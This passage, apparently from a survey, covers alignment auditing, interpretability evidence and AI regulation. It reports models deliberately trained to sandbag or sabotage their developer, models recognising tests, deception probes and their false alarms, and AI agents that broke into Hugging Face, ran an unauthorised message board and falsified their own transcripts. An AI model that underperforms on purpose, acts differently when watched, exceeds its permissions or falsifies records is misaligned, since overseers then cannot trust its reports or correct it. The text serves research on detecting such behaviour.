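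AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has something to find and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that does penalise false alarms. In this exercise, led by the UK AI Security Institute, the red team produced two models that deliberately underperformed on tests and three with odd but harmless habits. After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five correctly. It had missed one underperformer and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Probes for deception pointed to one of the underperformers but also raised false alarms. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two correctly, slightly below the average expected from random guessing. One blue team and five models are too few to give a reliable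 error rate, but the results show how easily auditors can mistake harmless models for underperformers.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Red teams usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. A natural fault would more likely develop alongside everything else the model learns. One could be much easier to find than the other, even if both make the model behave in the same way.

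Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that narrow training leaves traces that have little to do with the trained behaviour. They ran 33 narrowly trained models on unrelated web text and subtracted the original models' activations from those of the trained models, using only the first five tokens of each passage. The average difference pointed to the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it gave words such as "culinary". An agent with this information identified the general subject for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with them, compared with 39% for an agent without it after as many as 50.

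The researchers suspect a form of overfitting. Every training example shares a subject, so the model can do well by keeping that subject permanently in its activations. When they replaced this part of the activations with the original model's, predictions got worse on the training documents and, in two of the three models tested, improved on ordinary text. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. *Diff Mining* (2026) found similar traces by comparing output scores instead of activations. The comparison brought up words such as "kitten" in a model that had been given a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers.

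A tool may therefore succeed on a model with a planted behaviour by detecting traces left by the training. Both methods compare the model with its earlier version, which an auditor may not have. But the traces could also help tools that examine one model alone, and Sheshadri and colleagues list this as a limitation of AuditBench. They trained half of the models on documents about a single behaviour, and white-box tools did best on those models.

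Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. In their experiments, this weakened the traces considerably even when there was only a tenth as much unrelated text as training documents, though some models then learned the false facts less well. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found this less reliable. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

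Researchers trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless habits, such as recommending Italian food or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. How easily white-box tools could detect the habit still varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of the methods changed from habit to habit. For one habit, the researchers repeated the training with the data in a different order. This made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to be the main reason for the variation.

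Two more realistic ways of planting a behaviour usually made it harder to detect. One was to include it in the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, and the other was to train a fresh model on the answers of a model that already had it. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in models trained on another model's answers, compared with 41.1% in models trained on the behaviour directly. The models had only about a billion parameters, and none of the behaviours was dangerous, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. Even so, the results are a good reason to distrust any finding that rests on only one way of planting a behaviour.

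Unrealistic models aren't always easier to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities. When they retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered the most general ability. Their own 163 medical models had biases about patients' race, sex or age. White-box tools helped investigators find the racial bias, but honesty steering made the age bias harder to find. The correlation between a model's general abilities and how readable its bias was had opposite signs for race and sex. This evidence is correlational, but it means that we can't estimate performance on natural faults by subtracting a few points from a score on planted ones.

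### Why the games are still worth playing

Despite these faults, auditing games are among the few tests of a whole audit that have a known answer. They can show that a method fails, which is hard to establish on a model whose faults nobody knows. Without a planted aim, Anthropic could not have found that semantic search did as well as its autoencoder on the winning query. Researchers can also run games with AI investigators many times under the same conditions, changing one tool to see the effect.

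Some evidence suggests that success at finding planted behaviours carries over to real audits. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an Anthropic agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The agent found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models, and it also found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state. These results don't show how many unplanted behaviours the agent missed.

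A developer can also use planted models to test the audit it relies on. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports such a test of Anthropic's procedure. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and didn't flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, and the researchers claim only that the audit would catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. Because the test included only three saboteurs, the true detection rate even for models like these could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

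## Judging whether a whole model has been inspected thoroughly

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to judge it as a whole. Individual findings aren't always enough for that, even if they are all correct, because the search may have missed the layer, behaviour or kind of use that mattered.

### A protocol for grading findings

The fullest current proposal for grading interpretability work is in the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues. They complain that researchers use incompatible measures, pick examples on which their methods do well, and may leave out the failures. Their framework has five dimensions, and they think a strong method should do well on all of them:

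| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between scores and effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Share of prompts on which they have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new seeds, settings and wordings? | Agreement between runs with different seeds |
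| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Ablation, compared with random components |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Accuracy of their predictions with and without it |

Most dimensions have several measures, since a method can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose ablating a head lowers the model's score by 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts, and a method rates the head's importance on them at 10, 20 and 30. The ratings correlate perfectly with the effects, but they are ten times too large, with an average error of 18. An average effect also doesn't show how many prompts the components affect. An average of 3.2 could mean 3.2 on every prompt, or 6.4 on half of them and 0 on the rest. If the smallest effect that counts is 1, the components cover 100% of the prompts in the first case and 50% in the second.

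Some of the measures are lenient. Paraphrase consistency tests whether a component's effect s stays the same when researchers reword a prompt. For each prompt it is

1 − Var(s) / E(s²),

where Var and E are the variance and the average over the rewordings. If the effect is 2 with one wording and 4 with another, the variance is 1 and the average square is 10. The score is 0.90, although one effect is twice the other.

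The framework comes with a five-step protocol:

1. Name the model, the layers and the behaviours, and write tests with clear criteria for success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions, individual neurons, or probes if labels exist.
3. Apply the method several times with different seeds and settings.
4. Score it on all five dimensions.
5. Report all the scores, including the bad ones, along with failures, unexplained behaviour and the comparison with the baselines.

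Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other measures might suit a given case better, that the pass marks may lack a theoretical basis, and that a method's scores depend on the task. Scoring everything may also take too many resources in large studies, and the studies with people are slow and subjective. They offer the framework as a starting point for standardisation.

For a release decision, the framework's main gap is in its first step, because it grades only work on behaviours someone has already named. A team could follow the protocol perfectly for flattery and learn nothing about whether the model would sabotage its developer.

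### Behaviours and coverage

Auditors have to decide which behaviours to look for, and their chances of finding each one depend on how often it appears. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on the context. Anthropic argues that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. For context-dependent misalignment, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

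An audit can miss rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000. An audit of 2,000 randomly chosen conversations has an 18% chance of including at least one example, and the auditor would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance. A service that handles a million conversations a day would produce about 100 examples in that time. Looking inside the model doesn't necessarily solve this, because most tools read activations, which exist only for inputs someone has run. If none of those inputs brought the model close to misbehaving, the activations may contain no sign of the behaviour.

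The tested conversations may also differ from real ones in ways that affect the model's behaviour. The best-documented case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes using Anthropic's system card, the technical report released with the model. The model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios, but its output mentioned suspecting a test in over 80% of them. If the trials were independent, 0 out of 100 would normally rule out a rate above 3%, at 95% confidence. Steering the model away from the suspicion left the rate between 0% and 5% in most settings, but some directions raised it well above 3%. Random directions had no such effect. Anthropic pointed out that the previous model's rate was about 11% without any steering, and it thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded Sonnet of its principles. That may be right, but then the 3% limit applies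 only to situations that remind the model of its principles.

Coverage of the model itself is harder to measure. Henry describes an essay in which the interpretability company Goodfire claims that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Goodfire bases this claim on what it calls preliminary audits. It says that its one graph of a trillion-parameter model is a hand-picked slice and that it has not begun full audits at that scale. Even a correct label for every neuron would leave a lot unexplained, as the permutation dispute showed.

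No audit can cover everything, so auditors should at least write down what they covered. An invented example:

> We read layer 40 of 80, at 50 tokens in each of 2,000 transcripts. Of the transcripts, 1,900 were in English, and none had more than 100 turns. We looked for sabotage, deception of users and deliberate underperformance on tests. We did not examine the version with fewer safeguards, or runs in which several copies of the model worked together.

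A statement like this takes a few minutes to write and lets readers who plan to run the model in teams see that the audit is of little use to them.

### Access

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. White-box access lets them mount stronger attacks, study the model's internals and train it further. They also argued for "outside-the-box" access to things like training data, code, documentation and the developer's test results. Auditors should disclose what access they had, because readers can't interpret the result without knowing.

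The auditing games since then support giving auditors access to training data more than they support giving them access to activations. In Anthropic's blind game, the three teams that succeeded all found the answer in the training data. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools beat every white-box one. So an audit isn't necessarily thorough just because the auditors had access to the activations. But the games are a poor reason to withhold that access, because outsiders need it to check a developer's claims about its model's activations.

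A recent investigation shows how much access outsiders can get without being able to run the model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

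OpenAI had planned for two days but invited the investigators back twice. The second time, it gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts because METR had pointed out gaps in the first set. This was generous for an outside review, but the three investigators could not read all the material, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Henry quotes METR's statement that it could not query the main model involved, an internal research model, and that according to OpenAI, OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. Henry also searched METR's 91 pages for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them.

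Transcripts were probably the right evidence for reconstructing who did what, but motives are harder to establish. METR's conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automated scorer worked rests largely on what the agents wrote. The agents had also researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. Activations would have given the investigators evidence that didn't depend on the agents' writing, but activations can be tampered with too. Henry cites experiments in which a probe ended up detecting nothing, though only when the adversary had access to the probe or control over the model's training.

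According to The Decoder, METR now wants outside experts who investigate serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. For closed models, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs and reading its activations as a partial substitute. This might help flag suspicious inputs, but it can't test a claim about what the closed model was computing.

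### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an audit has covered a reasonable amount and found nothing. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how likely a hidden behaviour was beforehand and how often the audit would have found it. Let p be the prior probability of a hidden behaviour and d the detection rate. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability that remains after a clean result is

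p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

It is easier to see with 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden behaviour. An audit with a detection rate of 58%, the best tool's success rate in AuditBench, catches 58 of them and misses 42. The 900 harmless models also get a clean result. So 42 of the 942 models with a clean result have a hidden behaviour, or about 4.5%. Other detection rates give these results:

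| Detection rate | Probability of a hidden behaviour after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 31% | 7.1% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

The second row uses roughly the same tool's success rate on the AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from conversations. Nobody knows which row applies to a behaviour that arose naturally, so the true figure is also unknown. Anthropic's saboteur test doesn't settle the question, because it couldn't rule out a detection rate of 37%, which would leave a probability of 6.5%.

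The 58% is a generous detection rate because AuditBench doesn't penalise false alarms. A real auditor has to decide whether a suspicion is strong enough to report, and will sometimes flag a harmless model. If 30% of the harmless models failed the audit, only 630 would get a clean result, and the probability that a model with a clean result is harmful would be 42/672, or 6.3%. An audit that flagged harmless models as often as harmful ones would provide no evidence about whether a model is harmful.

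Repeating the audit has limited value, because repetition can't correct a blind spot in the method. For example, if there is an even chance that the method can't detect this kind of behaviour at all, and an even chance that it detects it 58% of the time, one clean result lowers the probability that the model has the behaviour from 10% to 7.3%. More clean results would lower it further, but never below 5.3%.

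Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that moved to practical tasks, has argued in an essay that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. If that is right, failing to find deception in a model is only weak evidence that the model isn't deceptive. Nanda still sees interpretability as one useful layer of defence among several. In a passage quoted by Henry, he writes that it adds value "so long as it has some signal and is de-correlated", even if it misses many things.

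Suppose a second method finds only 20% of hidden behaviours, but is just as likely to find those that the first method missed. If both methods find nothing, the probability that the model has a hidden behaviour falls from 4.5% to 3.6%. If the second method finds only behaviours that the first would have found anyway, the probability stays at 4.5%. An auditor with a fixed budget may therefore do better by adding a mediocre method of a different kind than by slightly improving a good one.

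Anthropic's argument in the *Risk Report* also combines several kinds of evidence. It gives four grounds for its claim about pervasive misalignment:

- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes deliberately designed to cause trouble
- the way it trained the models in question
- its alignment assessment of those models

Anthropic thinks each of these grounds makes unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable if they are independent, but they probably overlap. If the audits of earlier models had a blind spot and the current audit uses similar methods, the first and fourth grounds could fail together.

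Evidence from outside an audit can also weaken the reassurance it provides. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. An incident that auditors didn't foresee should raise the estimated probability of other hidden behaviours and lower the estimate of how often the audit finds them.

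### What developers publish

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A finding about the internals of one therefore applies to the other, although a finding about how easily people can misuse one may not. The system card's alignment chapter includes a white-box section.

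In one white-box analysis of test recognition, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts link the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

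Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a figure that weakens confidence in its own audit. But cheema objects that the wording leaves unclear how common test awareness was, and that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The second objection is more serious. The audit is too optimistic if the model behaves better because it suspects a test, and too pessimistic if the model treats a scenario as a game and misbehaves because nothing seems to be at stake. With 43% of transcripts affected, readers need to know which of these is more common.

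The scoring may also be unreliable. A score of 6 is a causal claim, since it requires the awareness to have shaped a choice. In the CHIVE experiments, tools that only read activations did not help predictors work out what had caused a behaviour. A judge who sees readouts that mention a test, and a transcript in which the model acts cautiously, could easily infer that the awareness caused the caution. Anthropic could check a sample by suppressing the awareness and rerunning the conversations, much as it did with Sonnet 4.5. If the choices mostly stayed the same, the 43% figure would be too high.

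OpenAI relies more on what its models write. After the Hugging Face incident, it stated that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim is about a monitor, not model internals, but it is specific enough to test by running the monitor on the saved transcripts, and on ordinary ones to see how often it raises false alarms. Henry found no more mention of interpretability in OpenAI's 51-page report on the incident than in METR's.

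Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey gives this trend as one reason for moving Anthropic's interpretability team away from its long-term aim of explaining networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

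Part of that work is running monitors that read a model's activations while it is in use, which Anthropic already does. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anyone deciding whether to release a model should therefore treat them as a backup that may catch a problem the other checks missed. A safety argument that would fail without the monitors is too weak by Anthropic's own account.

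It is also unclear what result would have changed a developer's verdict. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the misalignment risk from the 5.2 models is still low, but he describes the company's risk assessments as "a function of vibes", because people gather a lot of data and then form an impression. Anthropic could partly address this complaint by stating before an audit which white-box findings would delay the release, as a researcher can state beforehand what would refute a claim about a feature.

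### Letting others recheck the work

Outsiders who review a developer's assessment often review only the document. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting is. It does not aim to evaluate the models. This is useful, but a developer could get a good grade for describing a weak audit clearly.

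A review can examine the argument more deeply and still rely only on the document. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of it, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's check. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators. A review of this kind can find gaps in the reasoning, but it can't find a badly run experiment unless the report happens to reveal the mistake.

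The investigators of the Hugging Face incident saw much more, but their readers can't check all of it. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise, but readers can't verify this.

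Lan and colleagues want rechecking to continue after publication. They point out that many corrections to interpretability papers are already in blog comments, chat servers and private messages, where few people find them. Their proposal, continuous reviewing, has three parts. The first is a shared platform where anyone can post a failed replication, a negative result or a criticism too small for a paper. The second is guidelines that experts base on the practices that work there and revise as researchers learn more. The third is a system that records which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each new claim depends on.

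The third part, a record of dependencies, would help most with verdicts on whole models. For example, Anthropic's estimate that Opus 4.6 silently recognised tests in 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark depends on text descriptions of activations. Researchers later published several results on how reliable such descriptions are. A reader who looked up the estimate in the record would find those results attached to it, whereas now the reader has to know already that they exist.

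Lan and colleagues cite precedents from other fields, including a standard for what biologists must report about experiments that measure gene activity, and a framework doctors use to grade the certainty of medical evidence. They want the guidelines to set only minimal requirements, and they advise against trusting any audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. They admit that the platform would be of little use unless enough researchers took part.

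They also warn that a study that passes a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, so they want guidelines to be one consideration among many. Eftekharizadeh's cue direction in Llama-3.2-3B shows how this could happen. It would have satisfied a guideline requiring a random baseline, and failed only against the control with scrambled labels. Adding that second control required someone to think about what the first left untested, which a checklist item for a random baseline would not have prompted.

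Continuous review works best when outsiders can repeat the experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained natural-language autoencoders for popular open models, and other researchers have since tested the method on models such as Qwen and Gemma. Much of the evidence about the method's weaknesses comes from those tests. None of those researchers could repeat the audit of Opus 4.6, because they would need the model's weights.

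## What laws, standards and audit schemes require

Few rules oblige a developer to let outsiders examine a model's weights. Most laws and standards for frontier models, the most capable ones available, require documents, which a developer can write without checking whether they are true. One way to meet a requirement is formal compliance, which means producing the documents or taking the steps it names. The other is deep inspection, which means testing whether the claims in those documents are true, using methods that could show them to be false.

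### One claim, checked in two ways

Suppose a developer writes in its published safety framework, "Our probe detects deceptive answers." A reviewer checking formal compliance would ask for a description of the probe, a test report, the name of the person responsible, a record of management's approval, and logs showing that the probe runs. If the test report gave an AUROC of 0.97 on 1,000 sales conversations, half of them deceptive, the reviewer would confirm that the report exists, is recent and is signed by the right person. Even if everything in the file were honest, the probe could still miss most deception in real use, and these checks would not reveal it.

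Inspectors who wanted to know whether the claim is true would first pin down which checkpoint it covers and which answers count as deceptive. They would then run tests like these:

- Give the same transcripts to a language model that can't see the activations. If it scores 0.96, the probe adds almost nothing.
- Run the probe on a kind of deception that played no part in its training, such as hiding a mistake from a supervisor.
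- Run it on models trained to deceive and on harmless ones, without knowing which is which, and count the misses and false alarms.
- Check that the probe in service is the one in the report and that it reads the model now deployed.

They would also work out what the score means in ordinary use. Suppose the probe catches 90% of deceptive answers and flags 1% of honest ones. In a test set with 500 of each, it flags 455 answers, of which 450, or 99%, are deceptive. But if only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive in practice, a million answers contain 1,000 deceptive ones and 999,000 honest ones. The probe flags 900 of the deceptive answers and 9,990 of the honest ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right, and whoever reads the alerts will probably stop taking them seriously.

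The formal check still has some value because it identifies developers that can't produce any test report and gives inspectors a written claim to test.

People use the word "audit" both for testing claims about a system and for checking it against a list of expectations. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a definition that covers both: a rigorous evaluation of a system's core claims, expectations or standards. An auditor who works from a list of expectations may never test a claim. Diakopoulos also argues that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. Black-box access is the minimum, but an auditor who wants to know whether further training would undo a model's safeguards is better off with the weights. Testing a probe requires at least the model's activations.

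### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws on frontier models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of the duties apply to large developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois texts define this as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious incidents and publish a transparency report with each new model.

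| Law | Takes effect | Independent audit | Examination of internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | None | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | None | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Every year | Not mentioned |

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits by an independent third party from 2030, according to the official summaries of the bill's successive versions reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The legislature dropped the requirement before passing the bill.

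New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amending bill that went before the New York State Senate (2026) in January lists ten things a framework must describe, including risk thresholds, the use of third parties and incident response. None of the ten items requires anyone to examine how a model works. The bill mentions model weights only as something to protect from theft or tampering. The transparency report needs only summaries of the developer's risk assessments, and a developer can comply by putting the required information in a system card.

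The New York and Illinois bills both define a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's monitoring as a critical safety incident, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer must report the incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. A working deception probe might reveal such an incident, but neither bill requires a developer to have one.

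The three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could in principle include a false interpretability claim. But they exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed its probe worked, and had tested it the way researchers usually do, would have a good defence even if the probe turned out not to work. Whether a statement was reasonable may depend on the field's usual practice, and the audit by Joshi and colleagues suggests that overstatement is common. If researchers routinely compared probes with a text-only baseline, a claim made without that comparison would be harder to defend as reasonable.

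### What an Illinois auditor may ask for

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit terms described here come from section 10 of the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and they match Wilson Sonsini's summary of the signed law. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.

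The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also describe the audit's method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. Unless the descriptions of method and information are redacted, a reader could tell whether the auditor examined the model or only read about it.

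These terms don't require an auditor to look inside a model. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. "Materials" might mean only documents, and the developer may ban note-taking or insist that the auditor read everything on its premises.

The requirement can arguably be read more broadly, because the same section requires the developer to comply with its own framework and forbids false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to check those duties too. If the developer promises in its framework that a probe detects deceptive answers at a stated rate, the auditor probably can't confirm this without running the probe, but minutes of a meeting would be enough if the developer promises only to "consider interpretability evidence where appropriate". The depth of the audit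 may therefore depend on how specific the developer chose to be.

No one has been audited under the law yet, and a court or the attorney general might prefer the narrower reading. An auditor who wants to inspect a model's internals would be safer agreeing on access in the contract. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for companies of this size.

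### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document whose title, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain, uses President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

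1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The original accord had no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed to some, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

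The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor has nothing to assess. This may be harmless, since auditors need time to prepare.

On its face, the third layer requires more than the state laws do, because checking whether a control works is a form of deep inspection. If one of the controls is a deception probe, an auditor who follows the wording has to test whether it works. But the accord doesn't mention model internals, and a company could monitor alignment with behavioural tests alone. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, so it is unclear what would happen to a company whose auditor only read its paperwork.

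Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish, though the company could redact proprietary or security-sensitive material. This arrangement would give evaluators far more than any of the state laws guarantees.

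Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. He exaggerates, but METR's investigators did have to leave much of their reading at OpenAI to unreliable AI agents. Someone auditing the probe could learn a lot by asking the person who built it which versions failed. For now, outside evaluators depend on what companies offer. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates frontier models, describes the pre-release access that some evaluators get as voluntary.

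### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the EU's AI Act come closest to requiring interpretability, and both concern high-risk uses such as hiring and lending. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, known risks and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

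Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems has a significant adverse effect on them. If asked, the organisation that made the decision must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Neither article requires anyone to examine a model's internals or to show that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a bank rejects a loan application on the advice of a language model accessed over the internet, and explains that the main reasons were a short credit history and high debt. The explanation is clear, and the applicant may find it meaningful. But the bank can't see the model's activations, so it has no direct way to know whether the model relied on those facts or on the applicant's postcode. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, an explanation that is merely plausible can satisfy both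 articles.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems in most of the listed areas, including employment and credit, assess their own systems before putting them on the market, without an outside body. Fortune (2026) overstates the requirement by describing the assessment as external, which some people have read as a demand for independent auditors.

General-purpose models fall under separate rules, and developers can show compliance by following a code of practice published by the EU. Fortune reports that the code tells developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access to test them. Evaluators need more than the ability to send prompts if they are to test claims about activations. The Commission has stronger powers. When it evaluates a general-purpose model, Article 92 lets it request access through an interface or other technical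 means, including source code. It may use this power to inspect the model's internals, but it isn't required to.

### Technical standards and misleading explanations

The clearest official demand for faithful explanations is in a document that nobody has to follow. In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI:

- **Explanation:** the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
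- **Meaningful:** the people it is meant for can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output.

A system that invents its reasons can meet the first two principles, so the main safeguard is the third, which requires explanations to be accurate. NIST distinguishes this from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can give the right answer and the wrong reason. However, NIST offers no established test for deciding when an explanation is accurate enough.

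ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, covers explainability for machine-learning models throughout a system's life. It describes methods and gives guidance on which suit which aims and audiences. A company could follow this guidance and still use a method that fails on its model. For example, the input-attribution maps that failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights would still seem acceptable in a compliance file.

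Researchers have shown that a model's owner can also deliberately make its explanations look acceptable when the model is not. For instance, a lending model might discriminate by race while a standard explanation method attributes its decisions to income. A reviewer who reads only the explanations would approve the model. Changing an applicant's recorded race, leaving everything else the same, and comparing the decisions could expose the discrimination. Any rule that accepts an explanation as proof of compliance therefore needs a separate test of the model's behaviour.

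American bank supervisors have a better approach to such testing. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency ask banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. According to the guidance, these reviewers need the right incentives, enough competence, and enough influence for the bank to act on their findings.

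Effective challenge of the deception probe would need someone who didn't build it, who knows enough to ask for a text-only baseline, and who can have the probe withdrawn if it fails. This describes deep inspection quite well, although regulators wrote the 2011 guidance for things like credit models and it doesn't mention activations. They revised it in April 2026, so a bank should check whether the new version covers generative AI.

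### Levels of assurance

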